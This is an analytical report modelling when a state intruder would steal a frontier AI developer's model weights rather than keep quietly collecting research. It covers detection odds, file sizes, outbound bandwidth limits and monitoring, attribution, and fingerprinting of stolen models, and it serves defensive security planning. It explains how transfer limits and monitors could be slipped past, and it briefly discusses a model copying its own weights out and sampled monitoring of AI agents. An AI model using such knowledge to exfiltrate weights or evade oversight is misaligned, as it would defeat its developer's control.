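Both h and d can be calculated from Axelrod and Iliev's Persistence (P) and Stealth (S), if these are measured over a month. Persistence is the chance of keeping access without a theft, so h = 1 − P. After a theft, the intruder keeps access only if neither the usual risk nor the added one ends it, so Stealth is P(1 − d) and d = 1 − S/P. When Axelrod and Iliev set Stealth at half of Persistence, they in effect assumed that d is 0.5. Their periods last a year, so their figures for Persistence are not directly comparable with monthly ones. An intruder with a 5% monthly risk of losing access has a yearly Persistence of about 0.54, and one with a 20% monthly risk has a yearly Persistence of about 0.07.

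Suppose q is 0.9 and d is 0.8, so the copy will probably succeed and the developer will probably lock the intruder out. If h is 5%, continued access is worth 20 months of collection, and the theft is worthwhile only if the weights are worth more than 17.8 months. If h is 20%, continued access is worth 5 months, and the weights need to be worth more than 4.4 months. An intruder who is likely to lose access soon anyway has less to lose from the theft. Low Persistence favours early use in Axelrod and Iliev's model for the same reason.

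If the intruder has other ways into the network that would probably survive the theft, d might be 0.3. With h at 5%, the weights would need to be worth more than 6.7 months of collection. An intruder with several independent ways in can therefore be bolder than one who depends on a single stolen account, even if the developer is equally likely to notice the copying in both cases.

A developer that gets better at finding hidden intruders raises h, which shortens their stay. But if the developer gets no better at stopping large transfers, any intruder still inside has more reason to copy the weights soon. If an outbound limit or similar control cut q from 0.9 to 0.2, the weights would need to be worth 20 months of collection to justify the theft, even with h at 20%. Hunting for intruders and limiting outbound data therefore work better together than either does alone.

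If the intruder discounts the future at Axelrod and Iliev's rate of 0.9 a year, the figure of 17.8 months falls to 15.2, so discounting matters much less than the risk of losing access. Paulson and Griffin's point about losses can make a larger difference. If the developer's government has a chance a of tracing the theft to the right state, and that state would lose L as a result, the theft is worthwhile when qW > dC + aL. A 50% chance of a penalty worth 10 months of collection adds 5.6 months to the value the weights must have. For the intruder with insecure access, this more than doubles the requirement, from 4.4 months to 10.

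### How long the collection will matter

The value v/h assumes that the material stays useful for as long as the intruder can collect it. A state that expects a few months to decide the race in AI would not count the later months. If only the next n months matter, continued access is worth:

C = v(1 − (1 − h)^n)/h

With h at 5%, six months of access are worth 5.3 months of collection rather than 20, so the weights need to be worth only 4.7 months of collection to justify the theft. The table shows this figure for other horizons, with q at 0.9 throughout.

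| Months that matter | h = 5%, d = 0.8 | h = 20%, d = 0.8 | h = 5%, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 12.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 17.8 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

The horizon matters most to an intruder with secure access. An intruder with a 20% monthly risk of losing access will probably be out of the network within a few months, so it matters little to them whether the race lasts one year or ten.

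Some forecasters now expect the race to be short. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

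Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Lifland's team combined this estimate with several methods of extrapolation. Their own model, adjusted to match the estimate, gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

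Such forecasts can change fast, although Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their expectations had barely moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. If a state used the arrival of such a system as its horizon, and shortened that horizon from two years to one, the table's first column would fall from 12.6 months to 8.2. Copying the weights could then become worthwhile even if the network and the intruder's access stayed the same.

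The calculation depends on what the state's leaders believe about AI timelines, and forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics. A state that looked three years ahead would need the weights to be worth 15 months of collection, which is not far below the figure with no time limit.

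A short race can also change the value of the weights and of each month of quiet collection. If research is moving twice as fast, a month of a developer's notes may contain twice as many new ideas. Doubling v for the six-month case raises the requirement from 4.7 months to 9.4, measured in months at the old pace, which is still only about half of 17.8. The weights may lose value too if the state wanted them for something that would take years, but they lose much less if it wants a model that can speed up its own AI research straight away.

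Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American developer builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably obtain the training recipe and possibly the weights. They seem to think the recipe is easier to take. Their forecast makes waiting for years less attractive, but it also suggests that a much more valuable model may be only months away.

### Waiting for a better model

An intruder who would gain from a theft today might gain more from one next month. Suppose that the developer will then have a model worth g times as much. If the intruder waits, there is a 1 − h chance that they will still have access and can attempt the theft. Waiting is better when:

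(1 − h)(qgW − dC) > qW − dC

Each side is the expected gain over never attempting the theft. Suppose the current weights are worth 30 months of collection and next month's are worth 5% more, so g is 1.05. If h is 5%, waiting is worth 11.7 months of collection and stealing now is worth 11, so the intruder should wait. If h is 20%, waiting is worth 19.5 months and stealing now is worth 23, so the intruder should copy the weights immediately.

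For the intruder with secure access, the chance of losing access in the coming month is about equal to the percentage by which the weights will improve, so the two effects nearly cancel. Waiting is still better because it allows another month of quiet collection before the theft puts the access at risk. This intruder should wait for any improvement above about 2%, while the one with a 20% monthly risk should wait only if the next model will be worth at least 21% more.

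If the weights became 5% more valuable every month, the intruder with a 5% monthly risk would do best to wait 51 months, but the access would have only about a 7% chance of lasting that long. An intruder who made the best choice every month would therefore usually lose the access without ever attempting a theft, which to an outsider would look the same as a decision to stay hidden permanently.

Real models improve in jumps, which gives the intruder a clearer reason to act at a particular moment. If g were large before the theft and small after it, the calculation would lead to China's choice in *AI 2027* to pass over Agent-1 and take Agent-2.

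If the race lasts only six months and a stolen model is useful in proportion to the time left, waiting a month reduces its usefulness by a sixth. A 5% improvement is far too small to make up for that, so even the intruder with secure access should copy the weights now.

### Rivals, changing risk and what the defender knows

The calculation assumes only one intruder. If another state is in the same network, its mistakes can lead the developer to search everywhere and find both. If this raises h from 5% to 10%, continued access is worth 10 months rather than 20, and the weights need to be worth only 8.9 months rather than 17.8 to justify the theft. A rival might also steal the weights first and prompt the developer to tighten its security before anyone else can act. But a state may value the weights less if several of its competitors already have them.

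The calculation also holds h constant, although the risk of losing access changes over time. If the intruder learns that a new security system will certainly shut them out in three months, the three-month row of the table applies, and weights worth more than 2.5 months of collection justify a theft. Announcing a security upgrade well in advance could therefore prompt the theft it was meant to prevent, unless the developer limits outbound data first.

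AI may speed up these changes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI agents could help attackers respond to opportunities more quickly. But attackers are already fast, so defenders may gain more from extra speed, especially in installing known fixes widely. If that is right, temporary weaknesses will close sooner, and intruders will have less time to wait for the ideal moment.

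A more serious omission is that q, d and h are fixed, although the developer can influence all three and may do so in anticipation of the intruder's behaviour. *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models a defender who must decide when to mislead intruders, because deception costs money and may become less effective over time, and an intruder who adapts in response. A developer that expected a theft when a new model was finished could likewise strengthen its monitoring then, which would make the most valuable weights the riskiest to copy.

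The intruder may also be wrong about whether anyone has noticed them. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (2017) analyses a defender who can let a known intruder stay to learn from them. The defender's best choice is to remove the intruder immediately from a real system, but in some cases to leave them in a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract attackers, until there is nothing more to learn. Months of undisturbed access therefore don't prove that the developer is unaware of the intruder. If the developer is watching, any documents the intruder collects may be worthless, and an attempt to copy the weights may have no chance of success.

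Even an unnoticed intruder needs to be very good at hiding. Based on early experiments with a model of network combat, CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) concluded that a successful intruder must be "several orders of magnitude" better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting. Small daily risks add up quickly over a long stay. A 1% chance of discovery each day amounts to a 26% chance each month, which is worse than the insecure access in the examples above. To keep the monthly risk at 5%, the daily risk must stay below 0.2%. Intruders cannot measure such a small risk from their own experience, since even with a daily risk of 1% they would have about a three in four chance of going unnoticed in any given month.

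## How visible the copying of model weights is

How visible a copied model is as it leaves the network depends on the size of the file, the normal flow of outgoing data and how long the copying takes. In the calculation above, these three factors largely determine the chance that the intruder gets a complete copy (q) and the chance that the attempt ends the intruder's access (d).

### How large the files are

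The size of a weight file is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the number of bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly use two bytes, one byte or half a byte per weight. Using fewer bytes makes the model cheaper to run but stores each weight less precisely. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes at one byte each and 1.5 terabytes at half a byte. Elon Musk has given 3 trillion parameters as the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, two models from his company xAI, and 6 trillion as the size of Grok 5. Grok 5 would take up 6 terabytes at one byte per parameter and 3 terabytes at half a byte.

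Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, but in a February 2026 risk report it wrote of protecting "multi-terabyte model weights", which puts its largest models in the same range.

The size of an open-weight model is easier to check because anyone can download the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That is slightly more than half a byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

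A model can improve without getting larger. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The company made it by training Kimi K3 further, and its product site, Kimi, still lists it in the three-trillion-parameter class. Its score on one of Moonshot's own tests of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. If a closed developer improves its models in the same way, they become more worth stealing, while their weight files remain about as hard to move.

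### How much data leaves anyway

How visible the copying is depends on the size of the file relative to normal outgoing traffic. A 1.56-terabyte download is routine at Hugging Face, which sends large files to anyone who asks for them, but at a data centre that mostly sends text, a file of that size might exceed everything its customers receive in a day.

Outsiders have to estimate a developer's outgoing text traffic from the number of tokens it processes. In early 2026, researchers working on text compression estimated both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a frontier model at about 1 terabyte. If both figures are right, an intruder who could use all of the company's outgoing capacity for text would need about a day to copy a model.

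The researchers started from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and that handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They counted two bytes per token, assumed that about half the tokens were answers, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter.

The researchers made an arithmetic error. A trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes they used, so their assumptions lead to about 4 terabytes a day. But half is probably too large a share for answers, because customers often send a model long documents and get back a few paragraphs. A reader who replied to the researchers thought a tenth was more plausible, based on OpenRouter's numbers. That share lowers the estimate to 0.8 terabytes a day, which happens to be close to the original figure.

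The same reader made a separate estimate for Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, Google sent out about 7 terabytes of text a day, or 700 gigabytes from each data centre if it had ten, which was a guess. Google's monthly token total had doubled in the previous two months. Eight months of growth at that pace would increase the output 16-fold, to about 11 terabytes a day from each data centre.

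The reader concluded that a data centre's daily text and a frontier model's weights were both probably between 1 and 10 terabytes. A complete copy of the weights could therefore be between a tenth of a day's text and ten times a day's text. Someone watching the daily total would almost certainly notice a copy at the top of that range, but might mistake one at the bottom for a normal rise in use.

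These estimates cover only text. A one-megabyte picture is as large as half a million tokens at two bytes each, so a developer whose models make pictures or video sends out much more. Backups and research data also add to the total. This extra traffic makes a copied model stand out less, unless the developer keeps the machines that hold the weights on a separate connection.

Volume alone will become a weaker sign of theft if the amount of text per data centre keeps growing faster than the models. Google's traffic doubled in two months, whereas the sizes Musk gave for Grok only doubled between Grok 4 and Grok 5. More data centres would slow that growth by spreading the traffic out.

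An unreleased model may be easier to monitor. The machines that run Anthropic's Model 2, for instance, don't need to send text to the public, and a developer can keep much of its staff's traffic inside its own network. The developer could therefore set a far lower limit on outgoing data for such a model than for its public products. A model that speeds up AI research is also the one it would most want to protect.

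### Limits on outgoing data

In 2024 Greenblatt proposed that developers use the size of the weights as a defence by limiting how fast the computers that run the model can send data out. If separate equipment enforced the limit, even an intruder who controlled all of those computers could not exceed it.

The cap still has to let customers' answers through. Greenblatt thought it could be fairly low because models process much more text than they generate, and customers' prompts don't have to leave the data centre. Reasoning models also generate a lot of reasoning that customers never receive. The developer could also compress the answers, for example by running a weaker model outside the protected area to predict most of the stronger model's output, so that only the corrections had to cross the boundary.

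Greenblatt illustrated the idea with a future model whose weights took up 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book for every person on Earth, it would produce about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, this text would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. In a small experiment that accompanied the proposal, compression got below one bit per token, the rate at which the books would take up as much room as the weights, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

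Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing attackers from getting the weights without breaking into the building. He thought a serious effort to compress text and restrict uploads had about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

The 100-terabyte assumption has not held up well. With a 2-terabyte file, the books would be five times the size of the weights, even at a tenth of a bit per token. This helps explain Greenblatt's later doubts about outbound limits.

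Compression of customers' text has improved since then. The researchers who estimated OpenAI's traffic compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size, while a standard compression program typically leaves about a third. When they also let the model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, text from mathematics and coding tests shrank to about 3%, though customers may not want the shortened answers. If a service sends 1 terabyte of text a day and its model is 1 terabyte, a cap on outgoing data just large enough for the compressed text would lengthen a one-day copy to about ten days with compression alone, or a month with rewriting as well.

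Anthropic limited outbound bandwidth from the secure environments that hold its model weights when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It explained that its security systems can block suspicious traffic if unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary". To decide where to apply them, the company had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to other problems.

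Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems. In its longer report on the same protections, Anthropic described the limits as an experimental control and said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

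By February 2026, Anthropic described the limits as making a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a modest claim, and the company did not disclose the permitted rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limit is closer to 20 gigabytes a day, which would seriously hinder a thief, or 10 terabytes a day, which would hardly matter.

The February report also considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, could copy its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic thought that doing so unnoticed would require considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems, and would probably begin with a few highly suspicious actions. Yet it rated its weight-specific security measures as only a "weak mitigating factor", and relied more on monitoring the model's actions and on the model's apparent lack of any wish to escape. It called limits and monitors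 on network traffic "moderately effective" against a different threat, hidden flaws that the model might plant in code. Neither rating concerns human spies, but an AI agent working inside the company has some of the advantages of an intruder with long-term access, so the weak rating is a reason not to assume that the limits alone would stop such an intruder.

Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. And an intruder who controlled the data centre could run the model there without copying it. Greenblatt considered this a serious problem but probably much less harmful than theft of the weights, since the intruder would depend on the developer's machines and could lose access to them at any time.

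### How long a copy takes

The transfer time is the file size divided by the transfer speed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a 2-terabyte file takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second. At 100 gigabytes a day, the same file takes 20 days.

A longer transfer gives the developer more chances to notice it. At the 1% daily chance of detection used in the earlier example, the intruder has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days, but only a 37% chance for 100 days. The table gives the results for a 2-terabyte file, with a 5% daily chance for comparison.

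| Data the intruder can send | Time for 2 terabytes | Unnoticed at 1% a day | Unnoticed at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day | 2 days | 98% | 90% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 82% | 36% |
| 67 gigabytes a day | 30 days | 74% | 21% |
| 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 37% | 0.6% |

Transfer limits and monitoring depend on each other. If a limit stretched the theft to 20 days, most attempts would still succeed with a 1% daily chance of detection. Raising that chance to 5% would stop nearly two thirds of attempts, provided that the developer cut off the transfer as soon as it noticed.

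The daily chance of detection probably rises with copying speed, because a larger flow is easier to see. Suppose it is 5% at 100 gigabytes a day and 1% at 20 gigabytes a day, in proportion to the volume. The intruder then completes the copy unnoticed 36% of the time at the higher speed and 37% at the lower one, so going slowly barely helps. It would help more if the developer's alarm reacted only to sudden peaks, so a developer needs to add up outgoing data over weeks as well as watch it hour by hour.

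A limit can have a large effect on the intruder's choice. In the earlier calculation, the intruder has a 5% chance of losing access each month, and continued access is worth 20 months of collection. If there is no limit, and the copy is certain to succeed but the developer is certain to discover it afterwards and end the access, copying is worthwhile only if the weights are worth more than 20 months of collection. If a limit spreads the copying over 20 days, with a 5% chance of detection each day, and the intruder loses access only if someone notices during the transfer, the copy succeeds 36% of the time and the access ends the other 64%. The weights then have to be worth about 36 months of collection, even though discovery is less likely, because the intruder gets nothing from a failed attempt and still loses the access.

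In Dean's version of RAND's scale, the test is whether a developer could withstand an attempt to steal the weights within two months. To make a 2-terabyte copy take that long, the developer would have to limit the intruder to about 33 gigabytes a day, or roughly 3 megabits a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. If OpenAI's estimated terabyte of daily text came evenly from ten data centres, each would send out 100 gigabytes a day, about three times the limit. Compressed to a tenth of its size, each centre's text would be 10 gigabytes a day, well under the limit. On these rough numbers, such a limit looks workable for text, but probably not for a data centre that also sends out video.

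### Quiet collection moves far less data

An intruder who wants ideas does not have this problem with size. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of key insights a month with 2 terabytes of weights, and describes the bandwidth needed for the insights as "around a million times lower". But 2 terabytes is two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte. The ratio would be a million if the intruder had to take 2 megabytes of documents to get the kilobyte that mattered, although Dean does not give that explanation.

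The larger ratio is probably too high, because the intruder cannot know in advance which paragraphs will matter. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, since someone who took 2 gigabytes of notes and code every month would still move only a thousandth as much data as someone who took the weights.

Some collection involves no data transfer. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer had fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. If one of them passes those insights to a foreign state from memory, equipment at the edge of the network has no traffic to detect.

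Intruders can still be detected when they collect only a small amount of data. A remote intruder has to log in, search for documents and open them, and each step can leave a record. According to its May 2025 report, Anthropic gathers security records in one place, analyses them automatically for suspicious activity and runs systems that look for intruders on its network. It also uses decoys, which work equally well whether a thief wants one page or a terabyte, because no employee has a good reason to touch them.

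A developer can easily count every byte but can't examine every action closely. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company checks all the reasoning of its own AI agents in its most common setups, but only 25% of the consequential actions of its common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. Automatic filters then reduce the results to about 50 cases a week for people to review. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

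Those monitors look for misbehaving AI models, and a company may watch more closely who opens its research notes. But an investigator looking at a suspicious search must decide whether an engineer had a reason to read the file, while a transfer of 2 terabytes to an unknown address needs much less interpretation. This is the main reason to expect quiet collection to last longer than bulk theft, even at a company with good records.

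A bulk theft also leaves small traces before any data gets out. The intruder first has to find the weights, then get permission to read them or find a way to read them without it. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission then expires. An intruder using a stolen account might set off an alarm at this stage.

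### Exceptions, spare capacity and slow responses

Developers move weights around themselves, so a transfer of several terabytes is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so copies have to go to several companies' computers, and the same happens with each new model. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer interacted with the weights in their daily research in late 2024. To recognize a theft, the defender has to know which transfers are expected and where they are supposed to end.

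Every legitimate transfer also needs an exception to the outbound limit or a route around it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them. It required outside companies that run its models to have security equivalent to its own. Its examples of this security included access approval, audit records and simulated attacks, but not outbound limits, though the list may not have been complete. If one site applies a strict limit and another does not, the copy at the second site is easier to steal.

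Customer demand varies over the day, so a developer that set its limit at the average would cut people off whenever demand was high. It has to leave some spare capacity, which an intruder could in principle use. But the researchers' estimate of one day to copy a model assumed that the intruder used the whole allowance, leaving none for customers. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI would notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours.

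Spare capacity is therefore a better guide than the total limit to how long a copy will take. If a data centre normally sends out 400 gigabytes a day and its limit is 500, an intruder who does not displace customer traffic has about 100 gigabytes a day to use, and a 2-terabyte copy takes 20 days rather than four. A developer that can predict its traffic accurately can set the limit closer to normal use and slow the copy further.

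These copying times may all be too long, because researchers have found that a thief could shrink weights much more than defenders had assumed. To keep a given margin of safety, a developer should therefore set its limit well below what a model's published size suggests.

An alarm protects the weights only if someone acts on it before the copy is complete. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, but China gets the weights anyway. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026, the company shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is quick by most standards. In that time, an intruder sending data at 10 gigabits a second could have copied a 2-terabyte model three times. At 100 gigabytes a day, the intruder would have copied about 6 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the file.

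Automatic blocking could be faster than any human response, and Anthropic's systems can already do it. But a false alarm might cut off customers or interrupt a legitimate delivery of weights, so a company has a commercial reason to let a person decide first. The outbound limit then has to be low enough that an intruder can't copy out all the weights before that person responds, even at night or on a public holiday.

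## What discovery costs the intruder

In the argument for staying quiet, "discovery" covers three events with quite different consequences for the intruder. The developer may cut off the transfer halfway and save its model, or it may find traces of the transfer a month later, when the model has already been stolen. The third event is a government publicly blaming a state for the theft.

### Interrupted, found later, or blamed in public

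An interrupted transfer is the worst outcome for the intruder, who may lose access without having obtained the weights. Investigators also know which machine was sending the data and which account was controlling it, and the company still has the records.

If the developer finds the theft only after the copy is complete, the intruder has the weights and may have kept collecting in the meantime. In the earlier example, an intruder with a 5% monthly risk of losing access could expect another 20 months of collection. Immediate expulsion eliminates all 20. Expulsion six months after the theft reduces the expected total by 14.7 months, and expulsion after a year reduces it by 10.8, because by then the intruder has either collected more material or lost access for some other reason.

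After an intrusion is discovered, someone still has to work out which state was responsible before blaming it publicly. Even then, a government may prefer to say nothing, to protect its own sources or avoid a confrontation. A failed attempt can also lead to public blame, which would damage the state's diplomatic relations even though it never got the model.

The penalty can also come late. In May 2019, American prosecutors charged a Chinese national over the 2015 theft of data on nearly 80 million customers of the health company Anthem (Maurer and Hinck, 2019). A state that expects the AI race to be decided within a year or two would not care much about a penalty four years away.

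### What investigators can take away

At a minimum, the intruder loses one way in, such as a stolen account, which the developer can close in minutes. But a developer that had just lost its weights would look for others. Suppose the intruder has three ways in, and the investigators have a 60% chance of finding each. If the three have nothing in common, the investigators have only a 22% chance of finding them all. If all three rely on the same hacking software, finding one may reveal the rest, and the chance rises to at least 60%. Even if only one way in survives, the intruder has no spare and is more likely to lose access later.

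Investigators may also recover the intruder's tools. If the tools reveal a software flaw that only the intruder knew about, and investigators report it, the software's maker can fix it for every customer. The state then can't use that flaw against any of its other targets, including those unrelated to AI. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password has much less to lose in this way.

A human source can stay in place after an investigation removes every intruder from the network, as one does in *AI 2027*. But one employee knows only part of the company's work, and an employee who helped with the theft would be an obvious suspect.

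The loss is larger if the state is also inside other developers, because those developers are likely to search their own networks after hearing of the theft. Suppose the state has equal access to three companies, and stealing from one has an 80% chance of ending its access there and a 25% chance of ending it at each of the others. The expected loss rises from 16 months of collection to 26. If the state has a 90% chance of getting a complete copy, the weights would have to be worth 28.9 months of collection to justify the theft, compared with 17.8 if it had access to only one company.

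### How long hacking groups stay away

These calculations assume that an expelled intruder never returns, but the record of state hacking groups suggests otherwise. *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), by nine graduate students at Columbia University, compares what hacking groups did before and after someone exposed them. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that stays in its targets' networks for a long time. The table covers six of the groups, all tied to governments.

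| Group | Exposure | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 (China) | Security firm's report, 2013 | Stopped for 33 days, normal again after 153 |
| APT1 (China) | US charges, 2014 | None that observers recognised |
| APT10 (China) | Report by PwC and BAE Systems, 2017 | Disrupted for seven to ten weeks |
| APT10 (China) | US charges, 2018 | None that observers recognised |
| APT34 (Iran) | Large leak about its members and tools | Stopped for eight to ten weeks |
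| APT28 (Russia) | US charges, 2018 | Stopped for about three months |
| APT29 (Russia) | Several reports | No clear change |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | Reports and US charges | Carried on with the same tools |

The two Chinese groups disappeared after the charges, but the students thought China had probably moved their staff and targets to other units. They concluded that exposure usually causes some short-term trouble but does too little harm to change most states' decisions. Exposure may even make the groups more capable by forcing them to build new tools. APT1 relied on more than 40 families of malicious software, much of it custom-made, and had to abandon much of its equipment in 2013. APT10 began developing new tools continuously after a report that year, and later reports hardly slowed it.

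APT10's disruption in 2017 is the closest parallel to what a developer might do. Before publishing its findings, PwC worked with the victims to take back control of their networks while the group was still unaware. Even so, APT10 was working at normal capacity about ten weeks later.

These figures cover each group's activity against all its targets, so they don't measure how long a group would need to get back into one well-guarded company. The students also had to rely on public information and interviews, so a group that returned and hid itself better could be mistaken for one that had gone.

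The weights could be worth much less and still justify the theft if an expelled intruder could return. An intruder that could get back in after three months would lose at most three months of collection instead of 20, and weights worth 2.7 months of collection would then justify the theft. If getting back in also used up tools and effort worth four months of collection, the weights would have to be worth 6.2 months, which is still far below the 17.8 months required if the intruder could not return.

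An intruder who gets back in gains little if there is much less to collect. This may have happened to distillation campaigns, which often rely on networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90 to 99 percent. A spy inside the company has a different kind of access, and nobody knows whether a developer could protect its research notes as effectively. If it could, an intruder who returned to a tenth of the former supply would have lost the equivalent of about 18 of the 20 months.

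### Charges, sanctions and the 2015 agreement

In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel and Alcoa. *Persistent Enforcement* (Maurer and Hinck, 2020) counts 23 further sets of charges since then, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Most of the accused are unlikely to appear in an American court. The paper reports disagreement over whether such charges deter anyone, and cites Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams, who argued that charging Chinese hackers had not deterred the theft of trade secrets.

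The threat of sanctions worked better, at least for a time. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions over malicious cyber activity. Just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, China arrested hackers on a list supplied by the US government. The Cipher Brief called the arrests an obvious response to the threat. During the visit, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "for commercial advantage", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

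The security firm FireEye studied 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to Lawfare, it found a steady decline before the agreement, after which the theft of intellectual property fell rapidly to almost nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* reports a fall from 60 intrusions in February 2013 to a handful in 2016, and quotes a sceptic who thought the sample was too small to show a trend.

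The decline began before the agreement, so it must have had other causes as well. China was bringing its military hackers under central control at the time, and an anti-corruption campaign discouraged them from stealing for private profit. MIT Technology Review reported another theory, that ordinary commercial spying may never have been a priority for China's central government.

Some of the activity may also have moved or become harder to see. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article published a year after the agreement, intrusions were fewer but more focused, and the security firm Kaspersky had seen Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly triple in the first seven months of 2016.

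The restraint did not last, or was never complete. Three years after the agreement, the council's Adam Segal described a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany. Rob Joyce of the NSA also thought China was violating the American agreement, though he said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*

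Pressure seems to have changed how much China stole and how carefully, but did not end the theft. China had more reason to care about that pressure than some other states. The Columbia students thought China worried about its reputation and its appeal to foreign investors, whereas North Korea already faced so many sanctions that it had little left to lose. One person they interviewed thought Russia enjoyed the publicity.

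A state deciding whether to steal weights should count only the penalty that the theft would add, since quietly copying a company's code is also theft of trade secrets. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) recounts that in 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement, in a report that helped set the stage for tariffs. A state that stays quiet could therefore still be punished. But stealing a leading AI model might provoke a response that no ordinary trade secret would, and no precedent shows how severe it would be. The 2015 agreement might not apply, because a state that wanted a model for its armed forces could say that it was not seeking a commercial advantage.

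### Recognising a stolen model

A developer may discover a theft that nobody noticed at the time when someone uses the stolen model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious public model later reacted to the phrase in the same way, the developer would know where that model came from.

Researchers have developed subtler tests called fingerprinting. With *EverTracer* (2025), the developer includes special data in its own model's training and later checks whether a suspect model still shows signs of having been trained on it. *Stemma* (2026) gives a suspect model questions with a limited set of possible answers and maps the boundaries where its answer changes. Models derived from the original often inherit these boundaries, while independently trained models are less likely to have them. *Stemma* outperformed existing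 methods across several model families and ways of adapting a model, so further training by the thief would not necessarily hide the model's origin.

Fingerprinting depends on access to the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) distinguishes between cases where the developer can see the probability the suspect model assigned to each possible next word and cases where it can see only the words. *EverTracer* needs the probabilities, while *Stemma* works with answers alone. All three methods require the developer to query the model, which the developer can't do if a state runs the stolen model on its own closed network.

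Private use does not remove the risk. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also considers whether a developer can trace a text to its model when it cannot query that model. This is harder, and many existing techniques try only to tell machine writing from human writing. If such tracing became reliable, a state that used a stolen model to write propaganda, for example, would be publishing evidence of the theft. Researchers who work with the model might also reveal the theft, or the state's own AI might improve fast enough to raise suspicion.

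The uses that make weights most valuable to a state, such as speeding up its own AI research, are also the easiest to keep private. Selling copies or offering the model to the public is much more likely to reveal the theft. Even if the developer recognises its model a year later, it can expel the intruder only if the intruder is still in its network.

### Losing access without stealing anything

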